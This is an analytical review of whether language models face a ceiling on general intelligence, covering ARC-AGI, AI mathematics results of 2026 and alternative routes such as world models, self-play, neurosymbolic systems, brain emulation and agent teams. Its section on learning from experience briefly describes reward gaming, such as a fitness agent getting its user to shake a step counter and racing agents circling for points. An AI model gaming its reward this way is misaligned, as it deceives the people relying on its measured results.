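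Developers try to make up for fixed weights by having a model keep notes. Patel compares this with teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom plays once, writes down what went wrong and leaves. The next student reads the notes and tries. No student learns to play, however good the notes are. Some skills can be passed on in writing, though. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and some sample sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Without any change to its weights, the model translated about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.

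Byrnes argues that a model trained by imitation cannot acquire the kind of learning that comes from changing weights. AlphaZero, for example, starts with random weights and becomes a strong player by adjusting them over millions of games. Suppose an LLM is trained to copy AlphaZero's moves at every stage up to a certain point, and its weights are then fixed. To keep imitating AlphaZero as it improves, the LLM would have to work out the next million changes to AlphaZero's weights from the record of games, then play as if it had made them. No practical network could do all that through temporary activity alone, with its weights fixed. The argument is strong against imitation on its own, but weaker against reward training, which can favour models that make good use of notes. It does not apply to an LLM whose developers let its weights change during use.

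The Navier–Stokes result gives some idea of how far a group of models can get without learning in Byrnes's sense. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's figures of about 88 hours, 2.7 million messages between agents and roughly 130 billion tokens of output. Even an agent able to read a million tokens at once would have seen less than a thousandth of one per cent of that output. The agents had to pass on what mattered and drop the rest, and they did it well enough to finish the proof. But 88 hours is very short compared with the years a person takes to learn a profession. The agents could also all express their findings in mathematics, whereas much of what an experienced nurse or manager knows is harder to put into a message.

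### Adapting to unfamiliar problems

Chollet's objection rests on his definition of intelligence, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. By this definition, a program that has practised a million chess games may have great skill but little intelligence. Scores on familiar tests are therefore poor evidence of intelligence, since developers can increase a system's skill by giving it more practice.

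He designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test for the difference. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed space with yellow, or to continue a line until it hits a wall. The system then gets a new first grid and has to produce the exact second grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. The organisers keep the test puzzles secret so that nobody can memorise them.

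| Version | What is new | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | The original grid puzzles | GPT-4o: about 5% in 2024. A preview of o3: 76% in December 2024, or 88% with far more computation |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Several rules at once, or rules that depend on context | Reasoning models: a few per cent at launch. Gemini 3 Deep Think: 85% in February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Unfamiliar video games with no instructions | Leading models: below 1% at launch. People can complete every game |

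The jump from GPT-4o to o3 supports half of what Chollet had been saying. He had said that larger pretrained models would not raise the score, and over several years they barely did. Then o3, with reward training and long written reasoning, solved most of the puzzles within months. Chollet called this a surprising and important leap in the ability to adapt to new tasks. But OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, and its most expensive answers, at about $3,000 each by Ord's figure, were far from efficient.

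ARC-AGI-3 adds exploration: a player has to discover what the buttons do and what the goal is, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a person. Scores below 1% are strong evidence that the models of March 2026 explored badly, but weak evidence of a permanent limit, because models also scored a few per cent at best when ARC-AGI-2 appeared, and one passed 80% less than a year later. Each version has shown a real gap in the models of its day, but the repeated need for a new version is harder to interpret. Chollet's supporters can say that developers keep learning to pass a particular kind of test while the underlying weakness remains, and his opponents can say that the weakness keeps shrinking.

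Transformer reports a more general doubt from Adam Marblestone, who suggests that people may not be better than language models at learning everything, only "the things that are relevant in the human world". Evolution gave people a head start with faces, objects and social life, but not with predicting how a protein will fold. If Marblestone is right, tests built around human intuitions make the gap look wider than it would on many scientific tasks.

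### Whether imitation stops near human level

People often argue that a network trained to copy humans can at best become as good as humans. There are two reasons to doubt this, even for pretraining.

Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. An author can multiply two large primes in an instant and print the product followed by its factors. A network that has to predict the factors from the product faces a much harder problem. Training may never find a way to solve such problems, but its objective does not limit the network to the author's level of ability.

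A model that imitates people can also avoid some of their mistakes. Suppose that each of many chess players finds the best move 40% of the time and plays each of six bad moves 10% of the time. A network that learns these frequencies exactly and always plays the most common move will be right every time. Edwin Zhang and colleagues reported this effect in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained a transformer only on games by players rated up to 1,000, and it played at about 1,500. But when they trained it on players rated up to 1,500, it did not surpass them, and the effect can't correct a mistake that most people make.

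Reward training lets a model learn without copying anyone, but some researchers think it adds less than it seems to. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reward training. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when each had hundreds. This suggests that reward training had only raised the probability of answers the model could already produce. The result is good evidence about the training runs they studied, but it doesn't establish a general limit, because with enough attempts any LLM could "already produce" any proof. If a base model would need 10^20 attempts to find an answer that the trained model finds in one, the answer is obtainable in practice almost entirely because of the training.

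### New ideas and the mathematics of autumn 2026

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, told the publication Transformer that an LLM is "a very, very dense net", and that more data and weights make the net denser but always leave small holes. In this view, a model can recombine what it has stored but cannot create concepts that its fixed weights do not contain. Genewein and colleagues call a similar worry an "abstraction barrier" between human data and concepts beyond it. Cao's remedy is to join the LLM to a system that manipulates explicit symbols.

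The claim is hard to test, because almost any good answer might already be in the training data. Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, reported that its system had proposed a layered, butterfly-like structure for a strong, flexible, light sheet. When journalists at Transformer gave an ordinary LLM the same problem, it produced something similar, and scientists had been publishing papers about such structures for decades.

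Open problems in mathematics make a better test because nobody has published the answers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% as fully solved and 27% as solved in special cases, and that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven.

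It did this with little help. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says each result took, on average, about three hours of the computation behind ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. That is too little computation for many agents to have searched through possibilities for days.

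The proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November is a less clear test, even though the theorem is more famous. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with internal Claude models. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mocks an old name for LLMs and notes that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the models for months. He is right that this makes the proof weaker evidence of what a model can do alone, but his objection does not apply to the single-prompt results of October.

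The counts do not support another possible objection, that AI only finds counterexamples, which might need more searching than thinking. Only 78 of the 372 October results, or 21%, were counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of what people had solved in the past decade.

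The remaining question is whether the proofs contain new ideas or clever combinations of old ones. Many look like combinations. One October paper shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the spacing of prime numbers, has no zeros in a wide strip where mathematicians previously couldn't rule them out. Leech and colleagues note that the paper introduces a new sieve, but that its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. Roman Sauer, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found a trick from his own work in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He still called those solutions "deeply creative", and added that human mathematicians are also known for reusing a few tricks.

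The best evidence of something newer comes from the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Proofs in this area use a code, a way of writing a proposed solution with enough repetition that a checker can catch a false one by reading only a few places. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes messages about OpenAI's proof from Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She called the code "some alien craziness", unlike the long code and the short code, the two she would have recognised.

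Moshkovitz wrote this on the night of the release, and she also found the paper horribly written. She still suspects that a more natural proof exists, based on a code that people already know. But her surprise is evidence that the construction could not simply be assembled from the literature, because she was one of the people most likely to have seen how. A defender of Cao could answer that the new code is only another code, and that people came up with the idea of testing codes. By that standard, most human mathematicians have never had a new idea either. And if every new construction can be described afterwards as a combination, no result could count against the claim.

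The strong claim, that LLMs cannot go beyond what people have already worked out, is false. A narrower version has not been refuted. People chose the October problems, and computers can check proofs. In *Proofs and Prompts*, Nicholas Williams points out that mathematicians must also decide "what the good conjectures should be in the first place". Solving a famous problem is different from recognizing that a new kind of object deserves a theory. According to *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster credited the founding ideas behind his and Alpöge's blow-up results in fluid dynamics to two people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and not to any LLM.

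Some critics go further and deny that the AI results are proofs in the full sense. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that a proof must give people insight. Months earlier, Bessis (2026) opened his case in *The fall of the theorem economy* by quoting the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is understanding. This is a reasonable account of why people do mathematics, but it doesn't help find a ceiling on language models. It concerns what people get out of a proof, and a system could transform science with results that nobody understood.

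### Whether these systems are language models

Claude, which produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is an LLM. OpenAI describes the system behind the October papers only as an "internal frontier model" and gives no account of its architecture or training, but there is strong circumstantial evidence that it is also an LLM. OpenAI has published summaries of the model's reasoning, measures its work in tokens and compares its cost with that of ChatGPT Pro. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that ten earlier results, in August, came from an internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model. Willison, who follows these products closely, treats the Navier–Stokes system as an LLM without comment.

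The model is still more than a bare text predictor. It is most likely a pretrained network with heavy reward training and long reasoning, and in the Navier–Stokes case thousands of copies worked together. By OpenAI's account, the agents reached their solution before the formal check, which took another 17 hours and used a different model, GPT-6 Astra. Lean therefore confirmed that proof but did not find it, which counts against an argument Cao might make, that Lean supplied the symbolic half of a hybrid. Whether developers used Lean to reward the model during training is not public.

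If, contrary to this evidence, OpenAI had secretly replaced the LLM with a new design, its system would no longer be a counterexample to the critics' claims about LLMs. But the inference from those claims to a ceiling on AI would be weaker than before, because another approach would already be working.

### Predictions that people can check

Several critics have made forecasts specific enough to compare with what happened.

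| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022: even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong. Chatbots answered such questions correctly within about a year |
| Marcus, June 2022: in 2029, AI will still be unable to turn arbitrary published proofs into checkable form | Not yet due, but AI now does this for many research-level proofs |
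| Marcus, June 2022: in 2029, AI will still be unable to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | Not yet due |
| Marcus, March 2024: the year will bring several models at the level of GPT-4 and no robust cure for hallucination | Right |
| Chollet, June 2024: scaling up LLMs will not solve ARC | Right about bigger pretrained models; wrong about LLMs with reward training and long reasoning |
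| LeCun, 2025: human-level AI will not come "just by scaling LLMs" | Open, though developers have already added much more than scale |

Critics have been most accurate when they forecast that an existing method would not fix a known fault by itself. Models kept hallucinating for several generations, and pretraining alone did not produce strong reasoning. Critics have been least accurate when they said that models would never do something, or gave examples of what a model could not do. Developers can work on exactly those examples, and solving them may not require the ability the critic had in mind. djbinder recalls that people were mocking frontier models for failing at multiplication only a few years before those models began solving famous open problems.

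People who expected rapid progress were surprised too. On the evening before the Riemann news, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson criticises sceptics who promise to reconsider after the next breakthrough and then name a harder one. This criticism is fair when the new test replaces a claim that has failed, but not when the critic named the harder test from the start, as Marcus did with the kitchen test.

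### The gaps that remain

The critics' strongest remaining argument is that language models do not learn over months and years as people do. Notes, long inputs and teams of agents partly make up for this, but no result described here required a model to get steadily better at an unfamiliar profession while it worked. A fair test would put an LLM agent and a new employee in the same job for a year, with no outside retraining, and compare how much each improved. If the agent clearly failed, that would be stronger evidence against fixed weights than against language models, since developers could let an LLM's weights keep changing.

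Learning from few examples also remains a weakness. The ARC-AGI scores show that models can narrow the gap quickly on one kind of puzzle, and the driving comparison suggests that other kinds of AI share the problem. Whether scale can supply physical skill is also an open question, because working in a kitchen requires different training from understanding one, and text supplies only some of that training.

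The gap that matters most for an intelligence explosion is in choosing what to work on. Byrnes expects LLMs always to be worse than people at inventing a new AI paradigm, and the October results do not refute that, because someone else wrote the questions. But the results make it harder to defend his view by arguing that LLMs only repeat what they have read. A critic now needs to explain why a system that can invent a strange new code for a known problem could never find a problem worth solving itself.

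## Other technical routes to general AI

LLMs are the only broadly general AI systems in use today, but researchers are pursuing at least five other routes to general AI. Systems with a learned model of the physical world can guide a robot arm through short tasks. Programs that learn only from their own experience play board games better than any person but do little else. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI or emulated even a mouse's brain. Hybrids of neural networks with explicit rules, and large teams of agents, can do a much wider range of work, but mostly because they contain LLMs. In 2026, three companies working on learned world models or learning from experience each raised a billion dollars or more, and none has shown a general system.

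### World models

A world model predicts how a scene will change and how an action would affect it, so a robot can test actions in the model before it moves. The most direct way to build one is to train a network to predict the next frame of a video, pixel by pixel. But much of any frame is unpredictable detail. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field.

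LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary of the next frame instead. One training step for a robot runs like this:

1. An encoder network turns the current camera image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. A predictor network takes the embedding and an action, such as "move the arm five centimetres left", and predicts the embedding of the next image.
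3. The encoder turns the image that actually came next into an embedding too.
4. A training program adjusts the weights to bring the prediction closer to the actual embedding.

In the version that *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses, slightly simplified, the error is

‖*P*(*E*(*o*), *a*) − *E*(*o*′)‖²

where *E* is the encoder, *P* the predictor, *o* the current image, *a* the action and *o*′ the next image.

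No step rebuilds the image, so the encoder can ignore the grass, but it can also ignore everything else. If it gave every image the same embedding, the prediction would always be right but the model would be useless, a failure that *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) calls representation collapse. Ordinary LLM pretraining can't fail this way, because the right answer is a token that the network cannot change. To prevent collapse, Meta's V-JEPA 2 takes its targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a penalty that makes the embeddings spread out in a bell-curve pattern. That model has only 15 million weights and trains on one chip in a few hours.

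Researchers trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. They first trained an encoder to predict the embeddings of missing patches in more than a million hours of internet video. But *Physical AI* (2026) points out that video alone doesn't teach a robot what its own actions will do. So the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of the arm's movements.

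The researchers gave the robot a picture of the goal. The program sampled 800 possible actions, predicted the result of each and kept those whose predicted embeddings came closest to the goal's. It then sampled new actions near those. After ten rounds the arm carried out one action, and the planning started again. Planning took 16 seconds per action. Cosmos, a rival world model that works by generating video, took four minutes per action while testing a tenth as many possibilities.

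Assran and colleagues ran each task 20 times, with robots in two laboratories that the training data did not include. They compared V-JEPA 2 with Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
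| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for 62 hours of robot data, but for the pick-and-place tasks the researchers gave the robot pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the goal. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. The scores depend heavily on the set-up, since the robot did better at moving the box to a new place than at just grasping it.

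In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) removed the intermediate pictures and trained predictors with up to eight billion weights on data from 12 kinds of robot. Given only a picture of the final state, the largest model succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts. The comparison model, π0.5, which takes instructions in words and is built on a pretrained vision-language model, succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place attempts but never at lifting. The two models were trained and instructed differently, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better, but it gives no sign that JEPA has overtaken robots that use a language model.

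RoboJEPA does show that world models improve predictably with scale. A curve fitted to models of up to two billion weights closely predicted the errors of models with four and eight billion. In simulation, abilities appeared in a regular order as training computation grew:

| Ability | Approximate computation needed |
|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 10^20 operations |
| Move while holding an object | 3 × 10^20 |
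| Reach around an obstacle | 10^21 |
| Push an object towards a target | 10^22 |

The fitted curve also had a floor, and the models were already close to it. Changing the last part of training so that models predicted ten steps ahead instead of two, and using sharper images, lowered the floor. The apparent ceiling on performance came from one training recipe, as it did in the reward-training curves of Khatri and colleagues. The largest RoboJEPA run used about 10^23 operations, roughly a two-hundredth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, so nobody knows how this method would perform at the scale of a modern LLM.

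World models share a lot with LLMs. V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA are transformers that learn by predicting what is missing or what comes next, and they plan by feeding their predictions back in as input. Assran and colleagues also connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to an LLM, and the combination answered questions about videos better than other systems of its size. LLMs currently have the advantage of assigning a probability to every possible next token, whereas V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA give a single prediction even when a ball might roll either left or right. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), researchers have used only theory and toy experiments to test a JEPA that handles several possible futures.

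Other world models do generate pictures. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) turns a written description into a video environment that a person or an AI agent can move through. It creates each frame from the earlier frames and the latest action. Developers hope to train agents in these environments, but Transformer reports that a Genie 3 world lasts only a few minutes and that agents can do little in it beyond walking and jumping. World Labs, a start-up founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, criticizes such systems, including one of its own, for showing "what a viewer would see, not what is", so a city that looks perfect from the air may become incoherent when someone tries to drive through it.

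LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). World Labs raised $1 billion the same year. In September Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 at Meta and now leads AMI's work on world models, said AMI was in a "research and building phase". ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, adds that Marble, World Labs' platform for creating 3D scenes, looked more like a set of demonstrations than a focused product.

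The largest gap on this route is between moving cups and general intelligence. LeCun and his colleagues hope that a world model could plan a product launch the way it plans an arm movement, by predicting the consequences of each step, but no one has shown this. There is no camera image of a successful launch to compare predictions with, and the encoder would have to learn which facts about markets and people matter. Training data are also scarce. Transformer reports that start-ups pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry. It also quotes the head of one world-model company, who calls today's systems "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

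### Learning from experience

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is still the clearest example of a system that became superhuman without copying people. It started with the rules of a game and a network with random weights. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search then explores possible continuations. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

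*Q* + *c* *P* √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average result the search has found after that move, and *P* is the network's probability for it. *N* counts the visits to the position, *n* counts how often the search has tried the move, and *c* controls how much the search explores. Suppose *N* is 100 and *c* is 1.5. A move with *Q* = 0.3, *P* = 0.5 and 80 tries scores about 0.39. Another with *Q* = 0.1, *P* = 0.2 and 5 tries scores 0.60. The search tries the second move next, even though the first has had better results so far.

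AlphaZero then plays a move the search favoured, and continues against itself until the game ends. Training adjusts the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices, and its estimates towards the actual result. The search plays better than the network alone, so the network improves by copying it, and the improved network makes later searches stronger.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a leading program, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a match of 1,000 games, it won 155 and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, because it used its neural network to select which ones to examine. Genewein and colleagues use AlphaZero to show that a system can improve itself without redesigning itself. Its learning method stayed fixed, and all the improvement came from data that AlphaZero produced.

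Games suit self-play unusually well because they have three advantages that a task like running a hospital lacks. The rules are a perfect simulator, so a program can play millions of games at almost no risk. Every game ends in a clear result. And because the program plays against itself, its opponent is always exactly as good as it is, which keeps the games instructive.

In an essay of April 2025, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Sutton proposed a way to extend the approach to the real world. Their agents would:

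- learn over months or years, instead of starting afresh with each conversation;
- act through computers, instruments and robots as well as words;
- receive rewards from measured results instead of human opinions of their answers;
- plan by predicting the consequences of actions, and reason in whatever form works best, which need not resemble human thought.

For example, if a user asked for help getting fitter, the reward could combine heart rate, hours of sleep and daily steps. A second network would learn from the user's feedback how to weigh these.

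Choosing the reward is the hardest part, because an agent learns to increase the number it receives as a reward. A fitness agent rewarded for steps could earn more by persuading its user to shake the step counter. Transformer describes an OpenAI experiment in which agents meant to race boats drove in circles to collect points instead. Better measurements and human feedback can correct such errors, but a designer has to notice them first, which gets harder as the task gets broader.

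Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, suggest commerce as a source of rewards that are hard to fake, because someone can check whether a payment cleared or a shipment arrived. Both work for Alibaba, which runs such markets, so they have an interest in the answer, but the suggestion is sensible. These rewards can still be slow, though. An agent that orders a shipment may wait weeks to learn whether it chose well, while AlphaZero could finish a huge number of games in that time.

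An AI system can get more practice by learning inside a world model. Dreamer, a system that Physical AI discusses, trains on its own predictions of what would happen. DayDreamer, a version for real robots, taught a four-legged robot to stand up and walk in about an hour. However, any mistake in the world model becomes a mistake in the training. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes recent work by Ying Wang, LeCun and others on a world model that corrects itself while it plans, for instance when an object turns out to be lighter than expected.

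Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue the strictest version of this route, in which an agent learns from experience and play without imitating human data. The company raised over $1 billion in April 2026 and has no product yet. AlphaZero used the same learning method for chess and Go, but each trained player could play only one game, so it doesn't show that this route will work outside games.

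LLM developers already use much of this method, because training with rewards is also learning from attempts. One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated around 100 million more through trial and reward. It combined AlphaZero's training method with a pretrained language model. The two routes differ mainly in their starting point. A pretrained model begins with most of what people have written down, including their mistakes, while Silver's agent would have to discover language, or some replacement for it, by itself.

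### Neurosymbolic systems

In the 1970s AI researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and wrote the answers into a program as hundreds of if-then rules. People could follow the program's reasoning, but it lacked any knowledge the doctors couldn't put into words. Neural networks can learn such knowledge from examples, but they can also make invalid reasoning steps without detecting them. A neurosymbolic system tries to combine the strengths of both by using a network to make guesses and explicit rules to do the strict reasoning.

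AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in 2024, divides the work between a program that applies geometric rules and a small language model. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, the program first derives everything it can from the given facts. When it gets stuck, the language model adds something to the drawing, such as the midpoint of the third side. The program can then show that the two halves of the triangle match, so the angles are equal. If it had got stuck again, the language model would have made another addition.

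On 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the rules alone solved 14, and the rules combined with the language model solved 25, about as many as an average gold medallist. The language model chose useful constructions, and the rules ensured that every step of the proof was valid. Both parts were necessary, so the result supports the neurosymbolic route at least as much as the LLM route. The language model was trained only on computer-generated geometry, not on human text.

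Later results in mathematics favour LLMs. In 2024 AlphaProof and a newer AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six Olympiad problems, after people had translated the problems into formal language. A year later, reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary language, without a separate system of rules. According to OpenAI, a formal checker was used on the Navier–Stokes proof only after the agents had found a solution. LLMs no longer need explicit rules to find a proof, though such rules remain very useful for checking it.

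A supporter of neurosymbolic AI can fairly reply that modern agents routinely use symbolic tools. When an LLM writes and runs a Python program, the calculation follows explicit rules. But the LLM decides what to calculate, and no one has to design in advance how the work is divided between the LLM and the program. Such systems show that exact tools are valuable, but not that general intelligence needs rules built into its core.

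Robotics gives the idea a more independent test, because the learned part need not be a language model. Both *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* and *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) combine a JEPA with symbolic methods. Symbolic methods are appealing here because searching over long sequences of small movements quickly becomes impractical. If an arm has 10 possible movements at each step, there are 10^20 possible 20-step plans. A planner that works with a few named skills, such as "open the drawer" and "pick up the cup", has far fewer plans to consider, but someone or something has to supply the right skills.

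The largest gap on this route is that nobody can write down the rules of medicine or politics as AlphaGeometry's designers did for geometry. Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, wants to build a system that could add new concepts by itself, using a network of concepts that keeps changing as it works. The company raised $13.5 million in March 2026 and sells its platform as a source of scientific hypotheses. The platform includes an LLM, and the company has not shown that it can form new concepts across many fields.

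### Brain-like AGI

Brain-like AGI would use the brain's methods of learning without copying any particular person's brain. Byrnes has developed one of the most detailed versions. In his account, most of the human brain, including the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns during life. Older parts, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, contain innate reactions to things like pain, food and company, and they supply the rewards. The learning part builds a model of the world, proposes a plan and estimates how rewarding it would be. If the estimate is high, the person acts on the plan, and the actual reward corrects later estimates.

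Byrnes's main evidence that such a design can work is human intelligence. The human genome contains about three billion letters, or less than a gigabyte of information. That is far too little to specify each of the brain's trillions of connections, let alone knowledge of farming, physics or computers, so people must learn these subjects with some more general method. He concludes that general intelligence has a fairly simple core and that LLMs lack it.

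The argument is good evidence that an efficient learning method exists, but not of what that method is. The cortex has roughly a hundred million similar units, each with about six layers of cells. Byrnes acknowledges that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do, and that simulations based on these theories have no practical use. A non-profit called the Thousand Brains Project has released software modelled on these units, which recognises household objects by moving a sensor over them. As of 2026, brain-like AGI is therefore a research programme that has not produced a general system.

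Byrnes nevertheless expects fast progress once researchers find the missing method. He guesses that a human-level system could learn and run on a single gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the computation that developers used to train LLMs in 2022. He also thinks that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research. He compares this to AlphaZero, where most of the work went into reaching the level of a skilled player and surpassing everyone took little more.

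Other researchers doubt that the last step would be so short. They expect weak, inefficient versions of a new method to come first, and developers could combine these with LLMs. One critic estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one. Another points out that evolution works by small changes, so each part of the brain's method was probably useful when it appeared. But people copying the brain would not have to add the parts in the same order, and their copy might do nothing until the last part was in place, like a steam engine built piece by piece. Nobody can settle this without knowing the method, and the estimate of 30 person-years is little more than a guess.

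A brain-like AGI would probably use neural networks, prediction and reward, as LLMs do. The most important difference would be that its connections would keep changing as it worked. If LLM developers achieved this kind of continual learning first, the two routes would be much harder to tell apart.

### Whole-brain emulation

Whole-brain emulation needs no theory of intelligence. Its supporters want to copy a brain closely enough that the copy thinks as the original did. This takes three steps:

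1. **Scan.** Researchers preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software traces every neuron through the images and finds the synapses, the points where neurons connect.
2. **Model.** They work out how each neuron responds to its inputs, how strong each synapse is and how the synapses change with learning.
3. **Run.** A computer calculates the activity of all the neurons together, and a real or simulated body gives them something to sense and do.

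Scanning has made the most progress:

| Brain tissue | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 neurons | Wiring map, 1986 |
| Adult female fruit fly | About 139,000 neurons | Wiring map of the whole brain, 2024 |
| Mouse visual cortex | One cubic millimetre, about 500 million synapses | Wiring map with recordings of activity, 2025 |
| Whole human brain | About 86 billion neurons | None |

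The fruit fly map required about 33 person-years of human correction, even though software did most of the tracing. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 20 million person-years. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex produced 1.6 petabytes of data, and a human brain has more than a million times that volume. Automatic tracing keeps improving, so later methods may need less human correction than those of 2024 and 2025.

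The modelling step is the largest gap. A wiring map shows where neurons connect, but it is made from dead tissue, which reveals much less about how they behave. Researchers have had the worm's wiring for forty years and still have no emulation that reproduces all of its behaviour. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's wiring map into a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the simulation correctly predicted which other neurons would respond and help the fly extend its mouthparts. This is the best demonstration so far that wiring alone can explain some behaviour, although the simulated fly had no body and did not learn.

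Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated a mouse cortex with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the Fugaku supercomputer. The project tested whether Fugaku could run a simulation that large. It did not emulate a particular animal, because the team built the wiring from general data about mouse brains rather than a scan of one mouse. Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether even a superintelligence could simulate a full human brain.

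Brain emulation has less in common with LLMs than any other route here. It needs no human text or training by reward, although it uses neural networks to trace neurons in images. A faithful emulation of a person would have general intelligence from the start, because the person did. But the work of 2025 and 2026 is still neuroscience, and nobody has built an emulation that can do useful intellectual work.

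### Teams of agents

Genewein and colleagues describe a route on which no single model has to surpass people. They imagine millions or billions of copies of human-level systems, each perhaps many times faster than a person, and find it hard to argue that the whole would not be superintelligent. Their standard for superintelligence is what tens of thousands of experts could do working together for ten years. If 50,000 AI agents were as skilled and well organised as those experts but worked 20 times faster, they would finish the same work in six months.

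The computing power for this may become available. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for a decade, people could run ten billion copies of an AI for every one they can run today. Even if spending on hardware stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of a fixed amount of AI work to fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold fall each year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years.

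Agents could also have advantages that human organisations lack. They can exchange information much faster than people can talk, and an AI chief executive could in effect speak to every employee. They could divide up the work as well. Bullard's talk *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment* (2025) examined how to group AI systems with different skills so that together they could do tasks too complex for any of them. But Genewein and colleagues admit that today's teams of agents gain mostly from working in parallel and seldom from true specialisation. They leave open how much copies of the same model can add to each other's intelligence.

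Numbers and speed do not help equally. If a fraction *s* of a job has to happen in sequence, *n* agents who each work *v* times as fast as a person finish it sooner by a factor of at most

*v* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

If one tenth of a job must be done in sequence, a thousand agents working at human speed finish it 9.9 times faster than one person, and a million agents finish it just under 10 times faster. If each agent is 20 times faster than a person, the limit rises from 10 to 200. A collective therefore needs fast members as well as many of them, unless almost all of its work can be done in parallel. The formula also leaves out the time agents spend on coordination.

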